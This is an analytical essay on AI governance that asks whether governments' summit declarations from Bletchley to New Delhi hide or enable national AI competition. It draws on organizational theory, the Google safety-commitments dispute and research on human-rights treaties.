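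In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by 16 months, a year after 44 European chief executives had asked for a delay. This is good evidence that the EU responds to complaints about competitiveness. It is weak evidence that the EU retreated from its summit promises on frontier AI, because "high-risk" in the Act mostly refers to how people use AI, for instance in hiring or education, rather than to how capable a model is.

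### China and South Korea

China's competitive effort is large. Chatham House cites a forecast that Chinese AI investment would grow by 48 per cent in 2025, to $98 billion. Since August 2023, regulators have required security assessments for many public generative AI services, largely to control political content. Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that the Chinese AI Safety Network had weak links to the government and no publicly reported activities.

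China has been more active in cooperation than any other signatory, at least in form. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. The organization fits the declarations' call for countries to work together. Tanner and colleagues also see in it an ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI, and China presumably expects to influence an institution it hosts. Such an organization can serve both international cooperation and its host's interests, as the Bletchley summit did for Britain.

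Chatham House says China can't accept any verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. That would matter a great deal for a treaty, but it doesn't breach the Bletchley Declaration or the Paris Statement, both of which China signed, because neither provides for verification.

South Korea opened a safety institute six months after hosting the Seoul summit. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, supports the industry and imposes safety duties on developers of the largest models. President Yoon and his successor Lee Jae-myung both wanted the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The ministers at Seoul endorsed both safety and innovation, and Korean policy has pursued both, so there is little gap between the summit's declared aims and what South Korea did.

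### The British institute and the British growth plan

The UK is the best place to look for Brunsson's separation by subunit, because the same government set up a respected testing institute and drew up an ambitious plan for growth.

The government paid for the AI Safety Institute, Britain's main contribution to international safety, with money it had first presented as an investment in national strength. When ministers announced the £100 million taskforce in April 2023, they wanted it to secure "sovereign capabilities" and help make the country a "science and technology superpower by 2030". In June they turned it towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had warned against racing to build human-level AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November.

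Fourteen months later, a new UK government published its growth plan, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), to expand the British AI sector and spread AI through the economy. Ministers accepted almost all of its 50 recommendations. The government's progress summary, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), listed £68 billion in pledged investment and five "AI Growth Zones". National computing capacity for AI had risen from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs in a year (one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second), and the target for 2030 was 420.

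The two programmes answer to different groups outside government. The institute deals with researchers, the safety teams of AI companies and similar institutes abroad, while officials working on growth deal with investors, builders of data centres and regions that want jobs. A minister can truthfully point to the institute when talking to people worried about catastrophe, and to the growth zones when talking to people worried about wages.

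Brunsson's theory therefore describes the daily work quite well, but only the offices were separate. Both programmes belonged to the same department and, from July 2024, to the same minister, Peter Kyle. Matt Clifford, who wrote the growth plan, had led the preparations for Bletchley. The plan kept support for the institute's evaluations, and Kyle introduced it by saying that Britain should lead on AI's opportunities "as we have done on AI safety". These people knew about both programmes and saw them as parts of one policy. If the programmes contradicted each other, Krasner's version, in which leaders knowingly choose the gap between talk and action, would fit better than Brunsson's.

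I don't think the UK's AI growth programme and its AI Safety Institute contradicted each other. Growth zones and extra computing power break no promise that the UK made at Bletchley or Seoul. The institute is much smaller than the growth programme, but nobody promised to keep their sizes in proportion. When the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, its fundamental objectives stayed the same, according to Ritchie and colleagues.

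Britain's lack of a binding AI law is the better candidate for hypocrisy. In 2023 Kyle, then in opposition, responded to the Bletchley Declaration by demanding binding requirements and mocking Sunak as an "inaction man". Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto. The new government repeated the idea more vaguely in its first legislative programme but did not commit to a bill for that session. Chatham House judged in 2026 that the government had instead focused on securing American investment. The government clearly faced conflicting pressures, and the gap between its promise and its actions has lasted, though there may be more innocent explanations.

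Starmer made the promise himself and then didn't keep it, so a change of government doesn't explain why it was dropped. The two governments' positions also ended up surprisingly close. Sunak's government wrote in February 2024 that all countries would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable systems, but not yet. Starmer wrote in January 2025 that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate".

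*Lack of means* is a more serious explanation, but still a poor excuse. Chatham House calculates that the institute's £100 million is less than major AI laboratories spend in a week. Kyle complained of having to deal with companies "outspending our entire British state" on innovation, and his successor, Liz Kendall, said that Britain shouldn't try to outrun the US or China on data centres, as The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* reports. Britain is also a fairly small market, so companies might withdraw their products rather than obey unusual rules. But Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regime that builds on the EU's requirements and on what companies already promised at Seoul. A company that complies in Europe would have little reason to leave Britain over the same duties, and a government with a large parliamentary majority could have passed such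 a law.

*Ministries acting separately* can't explain much, since Kyle was responsible for both the law and the growth plan. Some of the pressure for growth did come from other parts of government. In January 2025, for example, ministers replaced the head of the competition regulator because they thought its plans to support growth were inadequate. But the whole cabinet had campaigned on the manifesto.

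The defence I find most persuasive is that these governments sincerely believe leading in AI serves safety. The institute can test models because companies let it, and strict rules might have made them less willing. A country with a strong AI sector and trusted testers may also have more influence over safety than one with a strict law and no industry. Kyle and Starmer may well believe this. But Labour could have made the same argument when it wrote its manifesto in June 2024, and if the government changed its mind later, it could have said so.

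The undelivered law therefore meets the first three conditions fairly well, but the broken promise was one Labour made to British voters. The British government has better kept the commitment it made to other countries at Bletchley, which was only to build risk-based policies. Those could include testing capacity, and the UK built more of that than almost anyone.

### Gaps in the other countries

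The same explanations remove most of the remaining candidates.

| Gap | Strongest rival explanation | Organized hypocrisy? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden praised cooperation and restricted China's chips | The texts did not clearly rule this out | No |
| The US signed at Bletchley and Seoul, then declared a race for dominance | A new government openly rejected the earlier language | No |
| France warned of catastrophic harm and lobbied against rules for large models | Bletchley left each country free to choose its approach | Yes, but the case is weak |
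| The EU promoted its AI Act and delayed part of it | The delayed duties mostly concern other systems | No |
| China called for cooperation and invested heavily | It made few promises that investment could break | Not shown |
| Trump ruled out mandatory licensing and forced two models off the market | An unexpected security threat | Possibly, but the words were not from a summit |

A change of government matters most in the American case. Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and an administration that says this is not hiding its competition behind safety language. But the change of government explains less than the speeches suggest, because the controls on technology exports to China began in Trump's first term, grew under Biden and continued in Trump's second. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced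 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the June 2026 order broadly continues the federal preference for voluntary testing, and that some of its tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked. The emphasis has moved from making AI systems safe in themselves to protecting the country from attacks.

The division of work among agencies explains little of the inconsistency in US policy. The Commerce Department houses both the testing centre and the office that controls exports, much as one British department ran both the institute and the growth plan. The president's 2026 order gave the leading role to the Treasury and the security agencies, with CAISI's parent body only consulted. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the new access framework will be connected to CAISI's tests at all. That could cause a lot of unintended inconsistency in future, but the president signs the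 orders and appoints the department heads, and so can't claim to be unaware of it.

The AI Action Plan includes an unusually practical version of the belief that leading serves safety. The White House reasons that because American companies are ahead, the dangers in their models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have, and studying them early would give the country time to prepare. This is a sensible argument for testing American models, but it supports staying ahead only if the government uses that time. A sincere believer would give up some of the lead for the sake of caution when leading and safety conflict. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In May Trump withdrew an order that might have slowed the industry, and in June the government held back two of the country's best models.

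France seems to me the only remaining case of organized hypocrisy towards a summit declaration. Macron was president throughout, so a change of leader can't explain France's conduct. Neither can a lack of means, because lobbying against a rule takes more effort than leaving it alone. France also never withdrew its words. It signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which warned of severe risk, and then a text in Paris that commended both earlier summits. French officials could reply that the Bletchley declaration called for "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation and that they thought the draft rules were neither. The Act that France eventually accepted did include duties for the largest models. To be confident, we would need to know what France proposed instead and which ministry was behind it.

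The American licensing case is unusual because the government controlled AI more than it said it would. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's "dangerous" order, and stated in the June 2026 order that nothing in its framework for frontier models authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Within weeks the government had forced one company to withdraw its models and had decided when another could launch widely. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only, and says that Biden's rules were small by comparison. Brunsson's suggestion that socialist governments find it easier to carry out conservative policies might apply here, since a president known for opposing AI regulation can restrict a model without looking like an enemy of the industry.

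There is no direct evidence that this is what happened. Export controls are also legally different from a licence to release a model, although their effect on the company may have been similar. And Mythos's hacking abilities might have alarmed any government into acting. The Center for American Progress, a critic of Trump, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Seeing the framework would help to settle how voluntary the system is. The administration reportedly completed it in August, but in November declined to give key documents about it to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

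## Whether the wording lowered the reputational cost of competing

A government can act against a declaration without gaining anything from having signed it. France, the likeliest case of organized hypocrisy towards the summit texts, might have lobbied against the EU's rules just as easily if it had never gone to Bletchley. For counter-coupling, where words in one direction make the opposite deeds easier, three premises have to hold:

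1. Competing openly would have cost the government standing with some audience.
2. Signing a declaration reduced that cost.
3. The reduction made it easier to compete.

The claim fails for a particular government and audience if any of the three is false, however much that government's actions differ from its words.

### Who would have objected

| Audience | Would open competition have cost a government standing? | What would show that signing helped |
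|---|---|---|
| Voters | Possibly, since many worried about AI | People who hear about the declaration object less to a competitive policy |
| AI researchers and safety campaigners | Yes, with those who had asked for a pause | They soften their criticism after the government signs |
| Other governments | Rarely, since many were competing too | They complain less about signatories than about others |
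| Companies and investors | No, most of them welcomed it | Nothing, because there was no cost to reduce |

Voters were uneasy about AI. In August 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

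These answers suggest that a government could lose support by loosening safety rules. They don't show whether it would lose support by subsidizing data centres or promising to beat a rival. Some people may want their own country to lead in AI precisely because they are frightened of it.

The first premise is most likely to hold for the researchers and campaigners behind the 2023 open letter, who objected to the race itself. They are few, but their opinion can matter disproportionately because ministers and journalists listen to them.

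### How people judge broken promises

There don't seem to be any experiments on AI declarations. The closest research concerns "audience costs", political scientists' term for the disapproval leaders face when they go back on their word. In a survey experiment published in 2007, Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge a president's response when one country invaded another. Participants disapproved more of a president who threatened to send troops and then didn't than of one who had stayed out from the start, although neither acted to stop the invasion. By the same logic, and contrary to the second premise, a government that promises cooperation and then races should look worse than one that simply races.

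Later experiments found limits to this effect. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz showed in 2012 that people were more forgiving when the president explained that new information had changed the decision. In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Chaudoin told some participants that a trade restriction would break an international agreement, which mattered mainly to those without firm views on trade. If AI is similar, a broken declaration would make little difference to committed campaigners, who already oppose racing, or to enthusiasts, who want it. It would matter to undecided people, who are probably the least likely to have heard of the Bletchley Declaration.

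The promise in the experiments is also much clearer than the one made at the summits. Participants learn about the threat and the failure to carry it out within a few minutes, whereas voters would have to hear about a broken AI promise from someone who had noticed it. A vague declaration might therefore reassure people without giving them anything definite to be angry about later. The second premise could still be true for an audience that hears about the signing and then stops paying attention.

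### The complaint against Google

In one well-documented case, a summit pledge made bad conduct more damaging to a signatory's reputation, although the signatory was a company. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. On 25 March 2025, it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public without publishing anything about safety tests. Just over two weeks later, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) contrasted the release with the company's earlier promises, including the one from Seoul.

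Google published a six-page safety document on 16 April. The document did not mention outside testers until Google updated it on 28 April, and the update did not name them. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter in August calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

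The charge is stronger on some points than on others. PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, set out its case in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Signatories had agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. In April, Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested this model, and PauseAI counts that as an explicit violation. On the late report, PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, since a company can assess a model without publishing the results.

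Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Its spokesperson added that the British institute and other testers check the company's models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google had withheld this information in April. The letter may not have been the only reason for the disclosure, but the reply came the same day. Political scientists call this kind of pressure rhetorical entrapment, in which others hold a speaker to earlier words by quoting them.

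The gain was small. Google did not name the other testers in its reply, and Nolan notes that Meta had published a similarly thin document for its Llama 4 model. OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

This episode also gives some support to the view that pledges protect governments. The parliamentarians wrote to Google rather than to British ministers, who had taken credit for securing the commitments but had not passed a law to enforce them. The company's pledge may have drawn criticism away from the government. But PauseAI hoped that holding Google to account would make future regulation easier to pass, so any relief for ministers might not last.

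Governments are harder to catch this way because they made so few specific promises. The earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul still gave critics a standard to judge them by. When the draft Paris Statement leaked, the AI blogger Zvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, called it "a betrayal of the previous two summits".

### Competition in plain view

A declaration might also protect a government whose critics can't see what it is doing. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, in *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (2012), studied this problem in 17 multinational companies that had all adopted social responsibility policies. They conducted 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, investors and regulators.

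The researchers asked outsiders to score companies' social performance and compared the answers with a rating agency's scores to estimate how much the outsiders could see. The outsiders overrated banks and food companies, whose practices were hard to observe. They were much better informed about chemical companies, partly because emissions data were public.

Crilly and colleagues found two ways in which companies' practice diverged from their policy. In "evasive" decoupling, managers deliberately did not carry out the policy. This happened where outsiders could not easily see the company's practice, managers treated social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk, and managers disagreed about what it required. In "emergent" decoupling, nobody intended to deceive anyone. Outsiders wanted different things, managers disagreed with each other, and local units acted independently. This happened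 even in industries where outsiders could see companies' practice.

Only three companies fit each pattern, so the results are suggestive at best. Poor visibility also did not always lead to deception. One food company carried out its policy thoroughly because its managers saw business opportunities in winning outsiders' trust.

Governments were open about their AI investments. Months before the Paris summit, President Macron said publicly that France was in an AI "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (Associated Press, in Dayton Daily News, 2025) reported that the French organizers hoped the event would attract investment and make Europe a credible contender alongside the United States and China. eTrade for all put the investment announced there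 at US$300 billion. Politicians don't normally advertise things they expect their audience to punish, so "evasive" decoupling poorly describes this spending.

The argument that the wording made competing less damaging to governments' reputations may fit less public conduct better. Few people follow the negotiations in which France pressed for weaker rules on large models, and the American framework for early access to models is still secret. Emergent decoupling fits governments whose ministries disagree quite well, but it explains only how a gap between words and actions arises, not why critics would forgive that gap once they saw it.

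Critics might also have chosen not to compare a government's policies with the declaration it had signed. Meyer and Rowan thought that outsiders often accept an organization's ceremonies at face value, and a scientist who had helped to prepare a summit, or a minister from an allied country, might have had reasons to do the same. To confirm that signing protected a government in this way, we would need to find people who knew about its competitive policies and criticized it less because it had signed.

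### With and without a signature

The signatories changed from one summit to the next, which allows a rough comparison. If signing protected governments that were competing, those that didn't sign should have faced more criticism or competed more cautiously.

| Government | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Competitive policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Endorsed | Heavy investment |
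| United States | Signed | Signed | Refused | Endorsed | Chip controls throughout; open talk of dominance from 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Signed | Refused | Endorsed | Growth plan from January 2025 |
| France | Signed | Signed | Signed | Endorsed | Investment drive, announced at the Paris summit |

The comparison is far from an experiment, because the texts differed, two of the four countries had changed governments, and each government chose whether to sign.

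According to CSIS, the hosts at Seoul invited China only to the ministerial meeting, so it had no opportunity to join the leaders' declaration. The Independent reported that China took part in the ministers' talks but did not sign their statement. The British hosts reacted mildly, noting in a UK Government press release that China had engaged in the discussions and that they looked forward to "continued engagement".

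China thus seems to have suffered very little for staying out, and its investment kept growing. This is some evidence of how other governments treat a country that doesn't sign, but almost no evidence of how voters or campaigners would react, because they have much less freedom to criticize the government in China than in Britain or France.

### The refusals in Paris

The American and British refusals are a better test because both governments face a free press and organized critics. The United States gave no official reasons, according to the Law Gazette. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that the Americans had raised concerns about the wording, which reportedly included "sustainable and inclusive AI".

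Vice President Vance's speech is the best guide to what the administration thought. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he says he has come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He makes four points: American AI should remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must be free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs. He also says that the United States leads in AI and that the administration "plans to keep it that way".

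Vance said America wanted to work with everyone present, under international rules that encourage AI instead of strangling it. But he suggested that large companies ask for safety regulation to keep out competitors, which casts doubt on the motives behind calls for restraint. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green call the speech a "candid appeal to national interest".

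The British government kept giving the same reasons for not signing. A minister repeated its complaint about global governance and national security almost word for word in an answer of 26 February, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Twycross (2025), another minister, repeated it in a letter to a member of the House of Lords in July. A spokesman for the prime minister also said "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*.

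The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the British government disagreed with. Tasioulas and colleagues think Britain wanted to stay close to the United States and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU.

Britain's objection about national security may have been real, because a terrorist could use a civilian model to help make a biological weapon. The ministers at Seoul had named this danger, but the governments in Paris left it out. The copy headed AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) does contain a note limiting it to civil uses of AI, and Britain had signed earlier summit texts with the same limit. eTrade for all offers a similar explanation, that Britain had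 staked much of its digital diplomacy on AI safety and disliked seeing the subject sidelined. Britain may also have wanted to please Washington.

### What refusing cost

The British government did lose some credit. The fact-checking charity Full Fact published *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), and the law firm Pinsent Masons thought some people would see an unexplained refusal as weakening Britain's claim to lead on trustworthy AI.

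Others approved of Britain's refusal to sign, for opposite reasons. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed it because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. Zvi, who fears that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the statement was "actively harmful" and Britain was right not to sign.

Reactions to the American position similarly split by whether people already agreed with Vance, much as Chaudoin's experiment would lead us to expect. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, praised the speech. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift", while Zvi called it "madness".

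The reaction to a country's refusal to sign is a rough guide to how much signing would have protected its reputation. Britain's refusal drew a few critical statements and a question in the Lords, which suggests that by 2025 its signature wasn't protecting it from very much. A country without Britain's respected testing institute and the credit from hosting Bletchley might have suffered more. Full Fact's complaint does suggest that signatures mattered to at least one organization, though it objected to the refusal, not to British plans for AI growth.

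Refusing to sign the Paris declaration did not change American or British policy either. President Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI three weeks before the summit, and the British growth plan had appeared in January. In July, Twycross wrote that the British government was still "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation", though it had no bill. Pinsent Masons seems right to suggest that the refusal was perhaps more a matter of "rhetoric and signals" than of a major shift in policy.

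### Everybody signs in New Delhi

A year later, both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact without having changed course. The Indian government's copy, from the AI Impact Summit (2026), lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Totals in news reports differ because endorsements arrived over several days. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organizations on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The Indian list includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

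The endorsers of the Indian declaration include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States, China and Cuba. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye did not endorse it.

The text was easy to endorse. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and "safety" and "risk" never appear. The governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" projects that others can join if they like. Their only statement about the dangers of AI is that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important.

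DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticizes the lack of specific commitments on enforceable safety standards and notes that the governments did not mention the UN's new scientific panel or its coming dialogue on AI. It also defends the hosts on the grounds that the organizers of earlier summits had not aimed at binding standards either. The summit attracted more than $250 billion in investment pledges, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

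The Trump administration refused to endorse the Paris declaration but endorsed the one in New Delhi. Between the two summits, it published a plan to win a race for global dominance in AI, so an attentive reader could not infer from its endorsement whether it would show restraint. The wording also did little to shield the administration from criticism for racing, because the governments promised nothing in New Delhi that racing would contradict.

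The United States rejected the Paris declaration but signed the New Delhi one, which suggests that the wording mattered to the administration. The Paris text, unlike the New Delhi one, listed avoiding market concentration among governments' priorities and reaffirmed the UN's role. If signing had no consequences, the United States could have signed both texts and ignored them. It may have rejected the first because it didn't want other governments to quote those words back at it, which again suggests that signing can expose a government to criticism as well as protect it.

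### Never worth much, or no longer needed

The third premise has the least support. There is no known case in which ministers overcame resistance to a competitive policy by pointing to a declaration. The Paris summit probably did help France compete by attracting investors and publicity, but that benefit came from holding the event and would have been much the same with a different text, or perhaps with none.

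The evidence may be weak because few people would have punished a government for competing, so the declarations never did much to protect governments' reputations. Or the declarations may have offered some protection in 2023, when famous scientists were calling for a pause, but less as open competition became respectable.

Events since 2025 are consistent with the second explanation. Biden and Sunak had presented national ambition together with safety, while Vance left out safety. By June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a joint statement in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI at a Washington summit on technology supply chains. A government that can sign such a statement with 34 others has little need to disguise its ambition to compete.

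But competition was respectable before Bletchley too. Britain's ten-year AI plan and the American chip controls came before the first summit, when there was no declaration to protect either government from criticism. The first explanation therefore seems to fit voters and other governments better. The second might still hold for the scientists and campaigners who wanted restraint, during the fifteen months between Bletchley and Paris.

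The evidence on safety advocates is mixed. Some gave governments credit for the summits. Zvi called the series "perhaps the most promising thing happening towards international coordination" on AI safety. If that hope made safety advocates more patient with governments that were also racing, the second premise would be true for them. But they kept asking for more. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Zvi quotes, recalled writing after Bletchley that later summits needed to move towards binding commitments. When the governments in Paris turned away from safety, the people who had hoped for most from Bletchley were among the angriest.

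## Whether empty promises block binding rules or prepare them

Anyone who wants binding rules on AI has to decide whether to welcome a weak declaration. Governments may use it as a first draft of stronger rules, or they may offer it to quiet demands for binding ones. Three years of AI summits don't provide enough evidence to settle this, but scholars have debated a similar question about human rights treaties for more than two decades, with much better data.

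### Human rights before and after ratification

In 2002, the American legal scholar Oona Hathaway published an early and much-disputed study of whether countries that had ratified a treaty treated people better than similar countries that had not. It covered 166 countries over nearly forty years and five subjects: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's place in politics. For torture, Hathaway used the US State Department's annual reports to rate each country from 1 to 5.

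In simple comparisons, countries that had ratified human rights treaties often had better practices. Once Hathaway allowed for other differences between countries, no treaty was reliably associated with better practices, and several were associated with worse ones. Hathaway's explanation was that a government that ratifies a treaty both accepts obligations and expresses support for a norm. It gets credit for the support immediately, and if nobody checks whether it meets the obligations, that credit can relieve the pressure for real change. This is very close to counter-coupling. An obvious objection is that a government may ratify because its record is getting worse and others are complaining.

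In a 2005 article, Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui examined government repression between 1976 and 1999. They counted how many of the main UN human rights treaties each country had ratified and measured how closely its citizens were tied to international non-governmental organizations. Ratifying more treaties was not associated with less repression, and was sometimes associated with more, but stronger ties to these organizations were associated with less. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called this a "paradox of empty promises". Governments ratified partly for show, but by ratifying they helped make human rights a standard that activists could use against them.

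Beth Simmons's book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) is more favourable to treaties. Because certain kinds of country are more likely to ratify, Simmons first modelled ratification using features that should have little direct effect on how a government treats people, such as the country's legal tradition. Simmons then looked at outcomes including torture, fair trials, child labour and girls' education. Treaties often helped, mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. There, a treaty could put an issue on the national agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court and people a reason to organize. Citizens of stable democracies needed this help less, and citizens of dictatorships could rarely use it.

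In 2014 Christopher Fariss argued that the ratings behind much of this research were misleading. Human rights monitors had gained better access and begun to count more kinds of conduct as abuse, so a government could get a worse rating without behaving worse.

Suppose that ratifying a treaty reduces real abuse by half a point on a five-point scale, while monitors become stricter by one point over the same years. The published score gets worse by half a point, and the treaty seems to have done harm. Comparing ratifiers with non-ratifiers in the same year would remove the error if monitors had become equally strict about everyone. Pooling all the years would not, because ratifications accumulate over time, so the analysis compares many strictly judged ratifiers with many leniently judged non-ratifiers.

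Fariss's statistical model lets the strictness of annual reports change from year to year. As a steadier measure, it uses records of mass killings and similar events, which researchers compile and correct afterwards. On the adjusted scores, ratifying the Convention against Torture is associated with better treatment of people. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the improvement depends heavily on the records of mass killings, and that such killings may have become rarer without any fall in torture.

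The evidence that empty promises do harm is therefore weaker than it looked in 2002. The evidence suggests they do good only when people are free and organized enough to use them.

### From treaties to declarations

The summit declarations lack much of what made treaties useful in Simmons's account. No parliament had to debate ratifying them, and lawyers can do little with them in court. Torture also has victims, whose families and lawyers have an immediate reason to organize, while the catastrophic risks discussed at Bletchley had no victims yet.

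Hathaway's explanation requires only that governments get credit for signing and that their compliance goes unchecked, so it might apply better to the AI summits. But the credit has to matter to governments, and Britain lost little by refusing to sign in Paris.

Fariss's warning is the one that applies most directly to AI. Since Bletchley, governments have set up institutes to look for dangerous capabilities, and companies have published more about their tests. A count of the known dangers of AI before and after the summits would show a steep rise, partly because detection has improved. That rise would not be evidence that the declarations had made governments careless.

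These studies compare countries that made a promise with countries that didn't. They do not measure whether a weak promise delays a stronger one. Following a single subject through successive texts helps answer that question. The Convention against Torture grew out of a non-binding declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1975. Two years later the Assembly asked for a draft treaty, and in 1984 it adopted one, with a committee to examine governments' reports. In 2002 a protocol added prison inspections.

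Hazardous chemicals followed a similar path. In 1989 two UN bodies introduced a voluntary procedure that helped countries refuse unwanted imports, and governments made it binding in the Rotterdam Convention of 1998. Forest agreements did not become binding. After treaty talks failed, governments set up a forum and then adopted a non-binding instrument. Weak texts have come before strong ones, but this doesn't prove that the weak texts led to the strong ones. In both successful cases, the binding text came nine years after the first, so it is too early to expect an AI treaty.

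### Floridi's case against more declarations

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of technology at Yale, thinks the AI declarations have become part of the problem. His *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026) distinguishes "iterative" soft law, which moves towards binding rules step by step, from "substitutive" soft law, which takes their place. European data protection was iterative, because decades of non-binding frameworks shaped the regulation the EU eventually passed. Floridi considers international AI governance mostly substitutive.

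Floridi compares such declarations to money, which loses value when a central bank keeps issuing it while the economy's output stays the same. If governments keep issuing declarations without becoming better able to enforce them, each one has less influence on what people expect and do. A first declaration may matter a good deal by settling an agenda, and a second may reinforce it, but a tenth or twentieth may mainly show that governments have made no further progress.

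In the title's version of "crying wolf", the danger is real every time, unlike in the fable, but people stop responding because they have learned that nothing follows the alarm. Floridi describes three ways this happens. Audiences tire of summits that all claim to be historic. They also start to see AI governance as a spectacle, and may come to distrust other institutions too. Companies and governments keep behaving as before, because taking part demands nothing of them and refusing could damage their reputations.

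Floridi uses the idea of a "governance illusion" to explain how declarations would block binding rules. Members of the public who see a lot of activity reasonably assume that somebody is in charge. Campaigners know better, but they use up their limited time on advisory panels and drafts. When they ask for a law, officials can reply that governance is already in progress.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Floridi cites research on false alarms, in which people learn to ignore warnings that come to nothing. That research may not apply when the danger is visible. Floridi's main historical example, the digital industry's codes and ethics boards from 2004 to 2019, is ambiguous. Floridi advised several of these projects and says from experience that the voluntary codes changed little, but the EU then passed a series of binding laws. The codes may have delayed those laws,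 or their failure may have helped make the case for them.

The summits also fit the fable rather badly, because the shepherd keeps raising the same alarm, while the governments came to say less about safety. Floridi writes that Bletchley, Seoul and Paris each "pledged historic cooperation on AI safety", but the governments in Paris had largely changed the subject, and those in New Delhi never used the word "safety".

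### Scoring the summit texts

Floridi offers four indicators for judging a text while diplomats are still drafting it:

- a sunset clause or a review mechanism
- an explicit link to a later binding instrument, with a timeline
- specific responsibilities for identifiable actors
- some duty to monitor or report, however small

Floridi considers a text with none of the four features "almost certainly substitutive", though a text with all four may still fail if governments lose interest. He classes the Bletchley, Seoul ministerial, Paris and New Delhi texts as substitutive. The only arguable exception among the prominent texts is the OECD's AI principles, which belong to an existing system of peer review.

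The verdict on New Delhi seems right, since the governments there left nearly everything voluntary. The other three are less clear-cut.

| Text | Review | Dated link to binding rules | Identifiable actors | Monitoring or reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Another meeting in 2024, but no review of promises | None | Mostly all signatories | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Threshold proposals intended before the next summit | A date, but only for proposals | Safety institutes, for sharing test data | Scientific reports on AI risk, but not on governments |
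| Paris Statement | Further meetings, but no review of promises | None | Governments through the UN, for a dialogue and a panel | None on governments' conduct |

Floridi says that the Bletchley signatories set no follow-up timeline. They did set a date for their next meeting, though they could meet without reviewing anything. The Seoul text comes closest to being iterative, because the ministers named a product and a date. Floridi mentions neither and credits the ministers with the companies' pledges, which were in a separate document. Floridi is correct that no government linked any of these texts to a future treaty.

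A yes-or-no score also does not show how the declarations changed over time. A series that became more specific up to Seoul and then lapsed looks more like an iterative process that stopped than one that was empty from the start.

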